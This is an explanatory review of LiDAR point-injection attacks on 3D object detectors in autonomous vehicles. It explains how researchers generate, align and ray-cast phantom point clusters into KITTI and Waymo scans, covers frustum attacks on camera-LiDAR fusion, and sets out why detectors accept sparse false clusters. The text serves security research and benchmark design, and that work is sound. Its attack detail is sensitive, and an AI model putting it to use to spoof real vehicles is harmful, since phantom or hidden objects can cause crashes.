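# Synthetic LiDAR point-cluster injection against 3D object detection

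## What does a LiDAR record, and what is point injection?

LiDAR, short for light detection and ranging, is a method of measuring distance with laser light. Many self-driving cars carry a LiDAR sensor, which records the positions of surrounding surfaces in three dimensions and works in both daylight and darkness. The sensor outputs a set of points called a point cloud, and a program called a 3D object detector uses the points to place boxes around cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Point injection means adding false points to a scan, either by shining light into the sensor or by editing the data afterwards. If the detector classifies a group of false points as an object, it reports a phantom, meaning a car or person that isn't there. A vehicle that brakes hard for a phantom can injure its passengers or cause a rear-end collision. Security researchers have studied the problem since 2015.

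### From echo to point cloud

A LiDAR sends out a short pulse of infrared light and times the echo. The pulse travels to a surface and back, so the range r is half the distance that light covers in the measured time t:

r = ct/2

where c is the speed of light. An echo that arrives after 200 nanoseconds puts the surface 30 metres away. Engineers call this direct time of flight. *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (2025) also describes sensors that modulate a continuous beam, and "flash" sensors that do without a scanning beam, but the early spoofing experiments all targeted pulsed sensors that scan. Nothing in the formula identifies where the light came from. A pulse from another source, at the right wavelength and within the time in which the receiver accepts echoes, produces a point just as a true echo does.

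The time gives only the range (r). The sensor gets the direction from the angle to which it has rotated (θ) and the fixed upward or downward tilt of the laser that fired (φ). Together, the three values give the point's position: x = r cos φ cos θ, y = r cos φ sin θ, z = r sin φ. The sensor also stores the strength of the echo, called the return intensity. A point cloud of n points is therefore a table with n rows and four columns, which is how *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) represents it. A common sensor with 64 lasers yields about 120,000 points per scan and ten scans a second, according to *Survey and Systematization of 3D Object Detection Models and Methods* (2022).

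A LiDAR normally records one point in each direction, on the nearest surface the pulse hits. A car therefore appears in the point cloud only as the sides that face the sensor, and the region behind it, called its shadow, contains no points.

The number of points on an object depends strongly on its distance, because the pulses leave the sensor at fixed angular steps and spread apart as they travel. A flat target of width w and height h, facing the sensor at range r, covers an angle of roughly w/r horizontally and h/r vertically. With steps of Δθ and Δφ between neighbouring pulses, it catches w/(rΔθ) columns and h/(rΔφ) rows of points. Multiplying the two gives

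N ≈ wh / (r² Δθ Δφ)

so that twice the distance leaves about a quarter of the points. Real traffic follows the rule loosely. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, counted the points inside the labelled boxes of KITTI, a public dataset of drives in Karlsruhe. Cars had 865 points on average at 10 to 15 metres, 208 at 20 to 25 metres and 51 at 40 to 45 metres. An exact inverse-square fall from the first figure would leave about 270 and 75. The formula assumes a fully exposed target, whereas other vehicles often hide part of a distant car, which may explain some of the gap. In any case a detector has to recognise a car in two thousand points close by and in fifty points far off. Pedestrians start from a lower count: 207 points at 10 to 15 metres.

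### What a detector makes of the points

A 3D detector outputs a box, a class and a confidence score for every object it finds. Seven numbers describe the box: three for its centre, three for its length, width and height, and one for its heading. The class is a label such as "car" or "pedestrian". The score usually lies between 0 and 1, and the software discards detections that score below a set threshold.

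Researchers decide whether a box is correct by comparing it with a box that a human annotator drew around the same object. They measure the match by intersection over union (IoU), the volume that the two boxes share divided by the total volume that they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. KITTI requires an IoU above 0.7 for a car, and a small shift can make a box fail. If two boxes of the same size are 4 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, and one is shifted by d metres along its length, their IoU is (4 − d)/(4 + d). The IoU drops to 0.7 with a shift of 0.71 metres lengthways or 0.32 metres sideways.

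Detectors differ mainly in how they prepare the points. Neural networks for images are designed for a regular grid of pixels, which a point cloud lacks. *A Survey on Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-based Machine Learning Perception* (Kim and Kaur, 2024) lists sparsity, irregular spacing and the lack of a fixed sequence among the properties that make point clouds hard to process. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) groups the solutions into three families.

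Bird's-eye-view detectors project the points onto a flat grid, as if seen from above, and then run an image network on the grid. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, works this way. The version that Cao and colleagues examined used a grid of 512 by 512 cells and computed eight fixed features for each cell, including the maximum height and the number of points.

Voxel detectors divide 3D space into small blocks (voxels) and learn from training data which features to extract from each block. PointPillars, which many spoofing studies target, uses vertical columns instead of blocks to save computing time.

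Point-based detectors process the points directly instead of dividing them into a grid. PointRCNN, the usual example, proposes candidate boxes from individual points, then corrects and classifies them in a second stage.

### Four ways to add a camera

A camera resolves detail that a LiDAR misses, but a single image does not show how far away things are, so many vehicles combine the two sensors. A set of matrices, called the calibration, maps each LiDAR point to a pixel in the image. For example, if a car parked 22 metres ahead appears in the camera image and has about 200 LiDAR points on it, the calibration maps those points to pixels on the car.

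In point-level fusion, also called early fusion, the system adds image information to the LiDAR points before 3D detection starts. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) describes the steps. A network computes visual features for each pixel, such as a score for "car". The system projects every LiDAR point into the image, looks up the features at that pixel and appends them to the point. Each of the 200 points on the parked car, originally a row of four numbers, now also has a high score for "car". A detector such as PointPillars then processes the longer rows.

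Feature-level fusion combines the data later, inside a single network. One branch computes learned features from the image and another from the point cloud, and the network merges them before it outputs a box. The network never produces a separate camera or LiDAR detection of the parked car. AVOD and EPNet are detectors of this type.

In cascaded fusion, a 2D detector first draws a box around the parked car in the camera image, and the system keeps only the LiDAR points that project into that box. These points lie within a frustum, a pyramid-shaped region that widens away from the camera. It holds the 200 points on the car and perhaps some from the road and a wall behind. A 3D network, such as the one in Frustum PointNet, then searches these points for the car. If the 2D detector misses the car, the 3D network does not search for it.

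In late fusion, the software processes each sensor's data separately and combines only the results. The camera's detector outputs a 2D box for a car, and the LiDAR's detector outputs a 3D box. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of 48 studies, describe the matching rule: the software projects the 3D box into the image and treats the two boxes as one object if their IoU exceeds a threshold. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, call this type "integrated semantic fusion" and include Apollo in it.

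### False light, false data and misleading objects

Articles on LiDAR security often put three quite different things under one heading.

One way to inject points is to send false light to the sensor. Cao and colleagues point out that such an attack needs no contact with the sensor and does not interfere with the digital processing, so the software receives the wrong measurements in the normal way. Petit, Stottelaar and colleagues first demonstrated this in 2015, in *Remote Attacks on Automated Vehicles Sensors*. In a laboratory, they relayed a LiDAR's own pulses back to it. The sensor faced a wall one metre away, and false echoes appeared at 20 and 50 metres. The sensor's built-in software classified the false walls as large unknown objects and occasionally as a car, but it could not track them and mistook one false wall for three new objects within half a second. The team could not make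 false echoes appear nearer than 20 metres.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2017) removed that limit in *Illusion and Dazzle*. Using a different sensor with 16 lasers, they controlled the distance of the false points and made some appear between the sensor and the spoofing device, which stood 12 metres away. They never obtained more than ten points at a time, in a strip two degrees wide, though later devices inject far more. They did not test whether any detector would recognise an object in the points. When Cao and colleagues reproduced the technique and fed various false shapes to Apollo, the software reported no obstacle for any of them. Whether false points lead to a false detection therefore depends on their number and arrangement.

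Jamming also sends false light to the receiver, but it doesn't create the shape of a particular object. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes an attack that floods the receiver until the point cloud is close to random noise, so the vehicle loses its measurements.

False points can also enter as data, with no light involved. *A workflow for generating synthetic LiDAR datasets in simulation environments* (2025) mentions the risk that an intruder might alter a scan on its way from the sensor to the computer, or replay an old one. In the research literature, however, it is usually the experimenter who edits the data. In this method, called data-level simulation, the experimenter adds the points that an attack is supposed to produce to recorded scans, then runs a detector on the result. Khan and Hasan inserted false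 points into KITTI files in this way and left the physical reproduction to future work. Such an experiment can show how a detector responds to a given set of points, but other experiments are needed to show whether anyone could create those points with light, on a moving car.

Two datasets supply most of the scans. KITTI pairs LiDAR scans from a 64-laser sensor with camera images. It has 7,481 samples with public labels, which researchers commonly split into 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation. The Waymo Open Dataset, from the self-driving company Waymo, is larger and contains continuous sequences, recorded at ten scans a second by a sensor that also has 64 lasers. In *ATLAS*, Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026) used 195 of its drives, each about 20 seconds long, to test detectors that draw on several scans at once.

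The remaining category is the optimised physical object, a real object built with a shape or texture that misleads the detector. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) describes objects placed on a vehicle that lower the detector's confidence until it no longer reports the vehicle. Hallyburton and colleagues note that designing such objects requires access to the detector or to a close copy of it. Every LiDAR point in such a scan comes from a real surface at the measured position, so a check for physically impossible points finds nothing.

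### Adding points and removing them

Point removal, the opposite of point injection, makes true points disappear from the scan so that the detector misses a real object. The danger is that a car fails to brake, rather than that it brakes for nothing. In 2017, Shin and colleagues achieved a crude form of removal by using a strong light to blind their sensor in one sector. Zhang and colleagues test injection and removal separately, with separate edited copies of the Waymo scans.

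Point injection and point removal overlap at the level of single points. A sensor that keeps one echo per direction cannot record both a false point and the true surface behind it, so, as Hau and colleagues observe, successful injection amounts to moving a measured point to a new position. The two can also overlap in the detector's output. Hallyburton and colleagues describe a "translation outcome", in which the attacker only injects points, but the detector reports a real car at the position of the false points and no longer at its own. The two terms therefore differ in the attacker's method and aim, rather than in the number of points gained or lost.

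### When an attack counts as a success

Nearly every study reports an attack success rate (ASR), the number of successful attempts divided by the number of attempts. Both halves of the fraction vary. For injection, four of the studies above use these definitions:

| Study | What counts as success | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | A vehicle at the target position, with confidence above the detector's default threshold | Edited point clouds |
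| Khan and Hasan | The right class, confidence above 0.5, and a box that overlaps the intended position | Edited scenes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Any predicted box with an IoU of at least 0.7 with the phantom's box | Inserted false objects |
| Hallyburton and colleagues, for "attackable" targets | A false detection near the points for at least one tested combination of point number and distance | Real target vehicles |

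For removal, Zhang and colleagues reverse their rule: the attack succeeds if no predicted box reaches an IoU of 0.7 with the real object.

The differences are large enough to change a result. A phantom car's box that is 1.8 metres wide and lies half a metre to the side of an otherwise identical intended box has an IoU of about 0.57 with it. Khan and Hasan would count this as a success if the class were right and the confidence high enough, but Zhang and colleagues would not. The "attackable" share is looser still, because it requires only one success among many tries. An attacker with a single try should expect a lower rate.

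## How is a synthetic cluster generated, lined up with an object in the image and inserted?

Most success rates in this field come from edited scans, so they depend on how the experimenter edited the scans. The experimenter makes a cluster of false points, chooses its position and merges it with the real points. If the detector also uses a camera, the cluster has to line up with an object in the image. A careless edit leaves errors that no real sensor would produce, such as two solid surfaces on one laser ray, and these can change how the detector responds.

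For example, a pedestrian 0.6 metres wide and 1.7 metres tall stands 25 metres ahead of a car whose LiDAR fires pulses 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° apart vertically. The pulses land 8.7 centimetres apart horizontally and 17.5 centimetres apart vertically, so 6.9 columns and 9.7 rows of them hit the pedestrian, giving about 67 points. At 50 metres both gaps double, and about 17 points remain. These counts treat the body as a full rectangle, so they are probably a little high. At 12.5 metres the same calculation gives 268 points, whereas Hau and colleagues counted an average of 207 points on KITTI pedestrians at 10 to 15 metres.

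### Where the points come from

Many studies cut the points of a real object from one scan and paste them into another. These recorded traces have realistic outlines and gaps, and an intensity for every point. Sun and colleagues cut 100 traces of partly hidden cars from the KITTI validation scans, five for each ten-point band up to 200 points. Khan and Hasan built a library of cars and pedestrians from KITTI training scenes. Zhang and colleagues took annotated vehicles from the Waymo drives and stored the points in coordinates fixed to each vehicle, so they could place it anywhere.

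A trace fits only the place where the sensor recorded it. To move one, Sun and colleagues rotate it around the sensor by an angle θ and then shift it by a distance τ along its new line of sight:

x′ = x cos θ − y sin θ + τ cos(θ + α)

y′ = x sin θ + y cos θ + τ sin(θ + α)

where α is the trace's original bearing. The rotation keeps the same side of the car towards the sensor, which a plain sideways shift would not do. Height and intensity stay as they were.

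Changing the distance causes more trouble. If the experimenter moves a pedestrian's trace from 50 metres to 25 metres, it still has 17 points, although a real person there would have about 67. Every second column and row is empty where real pulses would have hit the body. A trace moved from 25 to 50 metres has 67 points where only 17 rays pass, or about four points on each ray. Sun and colleagues correct part of this by shifting each point onto the nearest laser ray and discarding points beyond what their spoofing equipment could inject. They leave the gaps unfilled because they wanted sparse clusters of at most 200 points, whereas a fully exposed car 5 to 8 metres away has around 2,000.

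They also made 100 traces without any recording, using ray casting to calculate where a LiDAR's rays would hit a 3D model of a car. This let them choose the car's pose and hide parts of it. The rendered traces worked against the detectors about as often as the recorded ones.

Hallyburton and colleagues tested whether the points need to be shaped like a car. They drew each point's position from a normal distribution centred 1 metre above the intended position and 1 metre nearer to the sensor, with standard deviations of 0.5 metres sideways, 0.2 metres vertically and 0.1 metres in depth. About 95% of the values in each direction fall within two standard deviations, so the points form a blurred slab roughly 2 metres wide, 0.8 metres high and 0.4 metres deep. The slab is about as wide as a car but has no corners, roof or wheels. If the intended position is the centre of a car 4 metres long, the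 points are also about a metre inside the bodywork, where a LiDAR would never record any.

On Frustum PointNet, the slab did nearly as well as points cut from occluded cars. Hallyburton and colleagues found almost no difference between the two when they sorted the targets by distance, and a small advantage for the car shape at medium range when they sorted them by number of points. They report similar results for their other detectors. But the comparison relies on the "attackable" share, so it could hide a difference in how often a single attempt works. Frustum PointNet also outputs one object per frustum, so its task is mainly to locate the object rather than to determine whether there is one.

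The slab would be a poor fit for a pedestrian, because at 25 metres only about 45% of its points would fall within a body 0.6 metres wide. For pedestrians, Khan and colleagues instead generated clusters whose point density and distribution statistically match those of real KITTI pedestrians. In the example, this would mean about 67 points at 25 metres and 17 at 50, with most of them on the torso. Matching these statistics gives the right number and spread of points at any distance, which moving a trace does not. However, it does not guarantee that each point lies on one of the sensor's rays, or that the points form the near side of a solid body.

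### From a LiDAR point to a pixel

The experimenter then needs to know where the cluster would appear in the image. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues (2013), in *Vision meets Robotics*, published KITTI with calibrated and synchronised sensors, so every scan comes with the necessary matrices. *kitti util*, a helper script for the dataset, multiplies them in this order:

q = P · R · T · p

Here p is the LiDAR point, written as (x, y, z, 1). The added 1 lets a matrix shift the point as well as rotate it. T converts LiDAR coordinates to camera coordinates, using the distance between the two sensors and the rotation between their axes. In KITTI, the LiDAR's axes run forward, left and up, while the camera's run right, down and forward. R then rotates the point into the coordinates of the rectified images, whose rows line up between cameras. P contains the focal length in pixels (f), the centre of the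 image (c_u, c_v) and the offset of the particular camera.

The result q has three numbers. Dividing the first two by the third, which is the depth, gives the pixel's column u and row v. If the camera and LiDAR were at the same spot and faced the same way, the whole chain would reduce to

u = c_u − f y/x

v = c_v − f z/x

The division by x makes distant things small.

We assume the example's camera has a focal length of 720 pixels and an image centre at column 600, row 180. It is level and 1.7 metres above a flat road, and we ignore its distance from the LiDAR. The centre of the pedestrian's body is 25 metres ahead (x = 25) and 2 metres to the left (y = 2), so it appears in column 600 − 720 × 2/25, or 542. The head is level with the camera, so it appears in row 180, and the feet appear in row 229. The pedestrian's box in the image is about 17 pixels wide and 49 tall.

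In a real car, the distance between the sensors also matters. If the camera were 0.3 metres to one side of the LiDAR and the experimenter ignored this offset, a cluster 25 metres away would land 8.6 pixels from its proper place in the image, which is half the pedestrian's width.

### A box in the image gives direction but not range

If the centre of the body moves from (25, 2) to (50, 4), its column is 600 − 720 × 4/50, which is again 542. Multiplying x, y and z by the same number doesn't change y/x or z/x, so all points on a line from the camera project to the same pixel.

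The four edges of a 2D box define the four sides of the frustum, and a LiDAR point lies inside it if its image coordinates (u, v) fall within the box. The detector in *Frustum PointNets for 3D Object Detection from RGB-D Data* (2017) also cuts off the frustum at near and far planes set by the sensor's range.

Hallyburton and colleagues based the frustum attack on this ambiguity. The attack places false points in front of or behind a real object, inside its frustum, so the unaltered image still shows an object in that direction. Their simulations covered clusters of 2 to 200 points, placed from 10 metres in front of the target vehicle to 30 metres behind it. The attacker needs to know only roughly where the target is.

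The frustum widens with range but a person doesn't. If a cluster has the size of the pedestrian and moves back along the frustum, it fills less and less of the box:

| Range of cluster | Size of frustum there | Size of cluster in image | Overlap with 2D box (IoU) | Rays that hit the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 0.48 × 1.36 m | 22 × 61 pixels | 0.64 | 105 |
| 25 m | 0.60 × 1.70 m | 17 × 49 pixels | 1.00 | 67 |
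| 30 m | 0.72 × 2.04 m | 14 × 41 pixels | 0.69 | 47 |
| 40 m | 0.96 × 2.72 m | 11 × 31 pixels | 0.39 | 26 |
| 50 m | 1.20 × 3.40 m | 9 × 24 pixels | 0.25 | 17 |

Behind the pedestrian, the overlap is (25/r)². If a late-fusion system required an IoU of 0.5 before it matched a camera box with a LiDAR box, the cluster could stand no more than about 10 metres behind the real person. (The calculation treats both as flat and assumes that the detector draws its box tightly around the cluster.)

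The ground adds another constraint. A line from the camera through the middle of the pedestrian's box slopes downwards and meets the road at 50 metres, so a cluster centred on that line at 50 metres would be half underground. A cluster standing on the road at that distance fits into the upper half of the box, leaving the lower half without false points. An experimenter who moves a cluster far back must therefore accept a poor fit to the image, a cluster that is not on the ground, or a cluster 3.4 metres tall.

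About 67 rays pass through this frustum at every range, because the rays spread at the same rate as the frustum widens. At 50 metres, a cluster of 67 points would have to fill the full 1.2 by 3.4 metres to have one point on each ray.

### What a calibration error does

The projection is only as accurate as the matrices. *Auditing Targetless Camera-LiDAR Extrinsic Correction before Recursive Use* (2026) points out that engineers usually estimate the two sensors' relative position and rotation once, then treat them as constant, although vibration, heat and mounting tolerances change them on real vehicles.

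Rotation errors in the calibration shift the cluster in the image far more than translation errors do. *Agreement Is Not Accuracy* (2026) lists translation errors of about 3 to 10 millimetres for several calibration methods, though the methods measured the error in different ways. In the example, a 10-millimetre error moves the cluster by 0.3 pixels at 25 metres, while a rotation error of 0.5° moves it by 720 × tan 0.5°, or about 6 pixels. *Improvement on LiDAR-Camera Calibration Using Square Targets* (2025) reports that installation errors of one degree or even a few are common before calibration. An error of one degree would move the cluster by 12.6 pixels.

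The shift in pixels is the same at every range, but distant objects appear smaller in the image. At 25 metres, 6 pixels is 36% of the pedestrian's width, so about 24 of the 67 points land on the background beside the body. In point-level fusion, these points would receive the image features of a wall or a tree. At 50 metres, the same shift is 73% of the pedestrian's width, and about 12 of the 17 points miss the body.

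Simulations on recorded data avoid this problem. Khan and Hasan use KITTI's calibration matrices to align the false points with a patch that they insert in the image, and the detector uses the same matrices to fuse the points with the image, so the alignment is exact apart from rounding. An attacker would have to estimate the calibration from outside the car, which Khan and Hasan assume is possible, citing earlier work on passive observation and model fingerprinting. Khan and colleagues require only coarse knowledge of the calibration, but they do not measure how coarse it could be. A simple test would be to rotate the cluster by 0.5° or 1° around the sensor before inserting it.

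### Adding the points or casting the rays

The easiest way to insert a cluster is to append its points to the scan file, as Khan and Hasan do with KITTI. In set notation, the result is the union of the real and false points. Khan and colleagues describe their injection in the same notation.

If a wall stands 40 metres away, behind the false pedestrian at 25 metres, about 67 rays in the original scan pass through the empty space at 25 metres and hit the wall. A union adds 67 false points on the pedestrian but keeps the 67 points on the wall, so the pedestrian has no shadow. A sensor that keeps one echo per direction could not have recorded both sets of points. *LidarAugment* (2022), a paper on varying training data, describes the same conflict as two points on one pixel of a range image, a grid with one pixel for every ray.

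Researchers who add objects to training data have the same problem. According to *Real3D-Aug* (2022), the original form of ground-truth sampling inserts recorded objects as they are and removes any that collide with something, ignoring visibility and occlusion. Later methods address this in several ways.

*LiDAR-EDIT* (2024) starts with a dense, completed model of a vehicle. The user chooses only its horizontal position and heading. The program sets the vehicle's lowest point at the height of the nearest ground point. It then divides the space around the sensor into cells by angle and distance, works out which cells the sensor can see, and resamples the vehicle's points to match the scan's density.

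*DR.CPO* (2023) uses hidden point removal, which needs no cells. This method reflects every point outwards across a large sphere of radius R centred on the sensor, so a point at range r moves to range 2R − r and the nearest points end up farthest out. It then wraps the tightest convex surface around the reflected points and the sensor, and keeps only the points on that surface, which it treats as visible. *DR.CPO* applies the method first to each object alone, which removes the object's far side and thins distant objects, and then to the whole scene, which removes points hidden behind other objects.

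Sun and colleagues say they merged their traces with the scan "according to the physics of LiDAR". Zhang and colleagues give detailed rules for ATLAS, the benchmark they built from the Waymo drives. They choose a vehicle trace, place it on the ground 15 to 20 metres ahead of the car and up to 3 metres to either side, and rotate it randomly by up to 0.2 radians (11°). They then give its points intensity and elongation values that suit the new range. Elongation is a Waymo measurement of how much the returning pulse has stretched.

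Then they cast the rays. They convert all points, real and false, to range, horizontal angle and vertical angle, and sort them into a grid. The horizontal circle has 2,651 steps of 0.1358°, the sensor's own resolution, and the vertical direction has one row for each of its 64 beams. Each of the roughly 170,000 cells stands for one ray. Three rules decide what remains in a cell with a false point:

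- If the false point lies behind all the real points, they discard it.
- If it is the nearest, they keep it and remove the real points behind it. In 1% of cases they also keep the nearest of those real points, to imitate sensors that record a second echo.
- If it lies between two real points, they keep it together with the nearer one and remove everything farther away.

In the example, these rules would remove nearly all of the 67 wall points behind the pedestrian. If each point had a 1% chance of being kept, about half of the scans would keep at least one. The false pedestrian would therefore have an almost empty shadow, as a real one would.

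The rule for hidden points suits a phantom in open space, but it excludes the half of the frustum attack that places the cluster behind a real object. If a real pedestrian stands at 25 metres and the cluster is at 50 metres in the same frustum, every false point lies behind a real one, and the ATLAS rules discard all 17. Hallyburton and colleagues nevertheless made false points appear behind a real car in a physical experiment. This is possible because a false echo can reach the receiver after the true one, although whether the sensor records it depends on which echo it keeps. Their simulations leave the target's points in place. In one example, they added 20 random points around a position 7 metres behind a car that had 238 points. A sensor that records one echo per direction would have lost up to 20 of the car's points.

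### A phantom that moves with the car or stays on the road

Some detectors combine several scans, so a phantom has to persist across them. ATLAS divides each drive into blocks of 32 scans, or 3.2 seconds, and alternates between unaltered and altered blocks, starting with an unaltered one. A 20-second drive has three altered blocks. Six injection datasets combine two versions of the phantom's movement with three ranges of point count: 100 to 200, 300 to 500, and 500 to 1,000. Another six datasets test point removal. The twelve contain over 460,000 scans.

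In the first version, the phantom stays at a fixed position relative to the car, for example 17 metres ahead, for the whole block. This represents an attacker who drives alongside. On a bend, the phantom swings with the car and can pass through walls and parked vehicles. Ray casting then removes the parts behind real surfaces.

In the second version the phantom stands still in the world, like a parked car, which represents an attacker at the roadside. Zhang and colleagues place it in the last scan of the block, called the anchor. They use the car's recorded position and heading at that moment to convert the points to world coordinates:

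p_world = R p_car + t

where R is the car's rotation and t its position. For every other scan in the block they apply the reverse conversion, with the rotation and position for that scan. The phantom is therefore always 15 to 20 metres ahead at the end of the block. At 10 metres per second the car covers 31 metres between the first and last scans, so the phantom starts about 46 to 51 metres away and comes closer.

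A real object would gain points as it got closer to the sensor. A pedestrian's count should rise from about 13 points at 56 metres in the first scan to 67 at 25 metres in the anchor scan. ATLAS converts the same trace for every scan, and its published rules compare false points only with real ones and don't cover several false points falling in one cell. Unless the code keeps only one of them, a phantom with 500 points would be far too dense at the start of the block. With the example's ray spacing, only about 44 rays would hit the rear of a car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall at 50 metres.

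Zhang and colleagues' pseudocode has no step that checks whether the chosen position is free, which could affect the success rates they report. In traffic, a real car may well be 10 or 15 metres ahead and hide the phantom. If the benchmark still counts the hidden phantom as an attempt, the attack fails for a reason unrelated to the detector.

The other concerns the phantom's box. The main text describes centring the trace on its annotated box, while the pseudocode subtracts the average horizontal position of the points. These positions differ because on a car seen from behind, for example, most points lie on the rear, up to 2 metres from the box's centre. If the code shifted the points but not the box by that amount, a detector could place its predicted box correctly around the points and still fail the required IoU of 0.7.

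### Generating a dataset

The pseudocode below follows the ATLAS procedure and adds a check for free space, an optional check against the image, and a limit of one false point per ray.

```
for each recorded drive:
    divide the scans into blocks of 32
    for every second block:
        cluster, box = choose a trace or generate points
        choose a position and heading
            must be free of real objects
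            for a frustum test: must project into the target's 2D box
        if the phantom stands still in the world:
            convert cluster and box to world coordinates at the last scan
        for each scan in the block:
            if the phantom stands still in the world:
                convert cluster and box to the car's current coordinates
            set the cluster on the ground
            set intensities to suit the range
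            for each ray that contains a false point:
                keep only the nearest false point
                if a real point is nearer than all false points:
                    remove the false point, keep the real points
                else:
                    remove the real points behind it
                    (in 1% of cases, keep the nearest of them)
            save the scan, the phantom's box and the list of false points
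```

The ray rule here assumes one echo per direction, apart from the 1%, so it excludes ATLAS's case of a false point between two real ones. A frustum test behind a real object needs a different rule: the false point must replace the real point in front of it.

Every published method takes some shortcuts, and each one leaves a particular error:

| Shortcut | Physical error that remains | Where it occurs |
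|---|---|---|
| Append the points without casting rays | Two surfaces on one ray, and no shadow | Khan and Hasan; Khan and colleagues |
| Keep the trace's original height | The cluster floats or sinks where the road is not flat: by 0.5 m at 25 m on a 2% slope | Sun and colleagues |
| Keep the trace's original intensity | Echoes too strong or too weak: by a factor of about four between 25 and 50 m, unless the sensor corrects for range | Sun and colleagues |
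| Draw points at random around a centre | No surface, and points inside the body | Hallyburton and colleagues |
| Use the dataset's own calibration for both sensors | No misalignment, where 0.5° would cause 6 pixels | Khan and Hasan |
| Repeat one trace in every scan | The same points each time, without the small changes of a new measurement | Zhang and colleagues |

Some of these errors favour the attacker and others favour the defence. Exact calibration makes a phantom easier to accept, but a defence can look for a missing shadow. Errors in intensity could help either side. *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation* (2026), which inserts unusual objects into scans for a different purpose, uses a simple correction for intensity. It scales the object's intensities to the average of the scan and adds a little random noise to each point.

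An experimenter can also avoid editing by simulating the whole scene. *A workflow for generating synthetic LiDAR datasets in simulation environments* describes a virtual town with buildings, trees, cars and people, where a simulated vehicle records LiDAR points and images together. An object placed in such a scene automatically hides what is behind it, and the exact position of every sensor is available. However, the simulation leaves out weather and has only a limited model of sensor noise, so a detector trained on real streets may behave differently there even before anyone adds false points. This is a good reason to prefer edited recordings for this kind of test.

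## Why do detectors that use only LiDAR accept false clusters?

False points go through the same steps as real ones, as Zhang and colleagues note for their benchmark, but a detector could still reject a cluster because of its shape or surroundings. A false car of 60 points has only a few per cent of the points that a real car would return from close by, and most of the laser pulses pass through it. Detectors often accept it anyway because engineers train them to recognise cars from incomplete outlines, and no step compares the outline with the paths of the pulses.

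### From 60 points to a box

PointPillars (Lang, Vora and colleagues, 2018) is an example of a detector that uses only LiDAR. Suppose an attacker targeting it adds 60 false points 7 metres ahead, spread evenly over the rear of an imaginary car 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres tall. The rear of a real car that size would return about 2,260 points if the pulses were 0.2° apart horizontally and 0.4° vertically, as in the pedestrian example.

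The detector first divides the space around it into pillars, each standing on a 16 by 16 centimetre square of ground. For cars, the grid reaches 70.4 metres ahead and 40 metres to either side, which makes 220,000 pillars, about 97% of them empty. The false points fall into a row of about 11 pillars, with five or six points in each. A real car would have about 200 points in each of these pillars, but the detector keeps at most 100 per pillar and discards the rest at random, so about half of the real car's points never reach the network.

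Next, the detector describes each point by nine numbers. Four are its coordinates and intensity, three are its offset from the average position of the points in the pillar, and two are its horizontal offset from the pillar's centre. A small network layer turns these into 64 features. For each feature, the detector keeps only the highest value among the pillar's points, a step called max pooling.

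Max pooling discards the number of points in a pillar. For example, if a feature rises with height, a pillar with five points gets the same value as a pillar with 100 when the highest point in each is at 1.4 metres. The highest of five points will often be a little lower than the highest of 100, so the features differ, but far less than the number of points does.

The detector writes the pooled features into a grid like an image taken from above, with 64 values per pixel instead of three colours. Empty pillars contain zeros. An image network processes this grid at several resolutions. At each position, it starts from two standard car boxes, each 3.9 metres long and 1.6 metres wide, with one turned 90° from the other. For each box, it outputs a score and corrections to the position, size and heading. If two boxes overlap with an IoU above 0.5, the detector keeps only the one with the higher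 score.

A LiDAR directly behind a real car doesn't record the car's sides or front, so the detector has to infer nearly four metres of car from the rear. The detector makes the same inference from the false cluster, which also has no sides or front.

### The missing check

About 2,200 of the 2,260 pulses that a real car would block pass through the false car and hit something farther away. If the LiDAR is 1.7 metres above a flat road, roughly 750 of these pulses hit the road inside the area that the car's body would cover. The scan therefore has about twelve times as many points that are evidence against a car as points that are evidence for one.

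The pillars preserve some of this evidence, since the road points fill the squares just beyond the false rear. However, training doesn't require the network to use it. Lang and colleagues train PointPillars to minimise a weighted sum of three errors, in the box's position and size, in its class and in its direction. None of them depends on where a pulse travelled. Ordinary training scans also contain no see-through cars for the network to learn to reject.

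The detector loses other evidence when it builds the grid. Hu, Ziglar and colleagues (2019) explain in *What You See is What You Get* that a LiDAR measures empty space as well as surfaces. If a pulse returns from 40 metres, its path up to that distance must be empty, while the space beyond is unknown. A list of points doesn't record this difference. In the pillar grid, a square that pulses have crossed and a square that no pulse could reach both contain zeros.

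Hu and colleagues recovered the information by tracing each ray through a 3D grid and marking every cell as free, occupied or unknown. They gave this map to PointPillars as a second input. On the public nuScenes dataset, the detector's mean average precision, which penalizes both missed objects and false detections, rose from 31.5% to 35.4%. Part of the gain came from other changes to the network and its training. In a simpler version that used single scans, the map alone added 1.4 percentage points overall and 7.5 for pedestrians, who return few LiDAR points. This is good evidence that the standard input leaves out useful information. However, Hu and colleagues didn't inject false points, so a detector with such a map might still accept them.

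*SSC-Priors* (2026), a paper on filling in the unseen parts of a scene, reports that software still commonly treats a LiDAR scan as an unordered set of points and discards the sensor's geometry.

### Point-based and bird's-eye-view detectors

*PointRCNN* (Shi, Wang and Li, 2018) trains a first-stage network to classify each point as foreground (part of an object) or background, using the points around it. The network proposes a box from each foreground point. The detector then slightly enlarges the best of these boxes and passes the points inside each one to the second-stage network.

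Before this second stage, the detector shifts and rotates the points so that the proposed box is at the origin and faces along one axis. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that this matters because objects can face in any direction. The change of coordinates also gives a cluster almost the same coordinates at 7 metres as at 35. Shi and colleagues added each point's distance from the sensor as an extra value because their method otherwise loses depth information and distant objects have far fewer points. The second network therefore has the information to learn that 60 points are too few for an exposed car at 7 metres. But most of the points behind the false car lie outside the enlarged box, so they can affect the score only indirectly, through features from the first stage.

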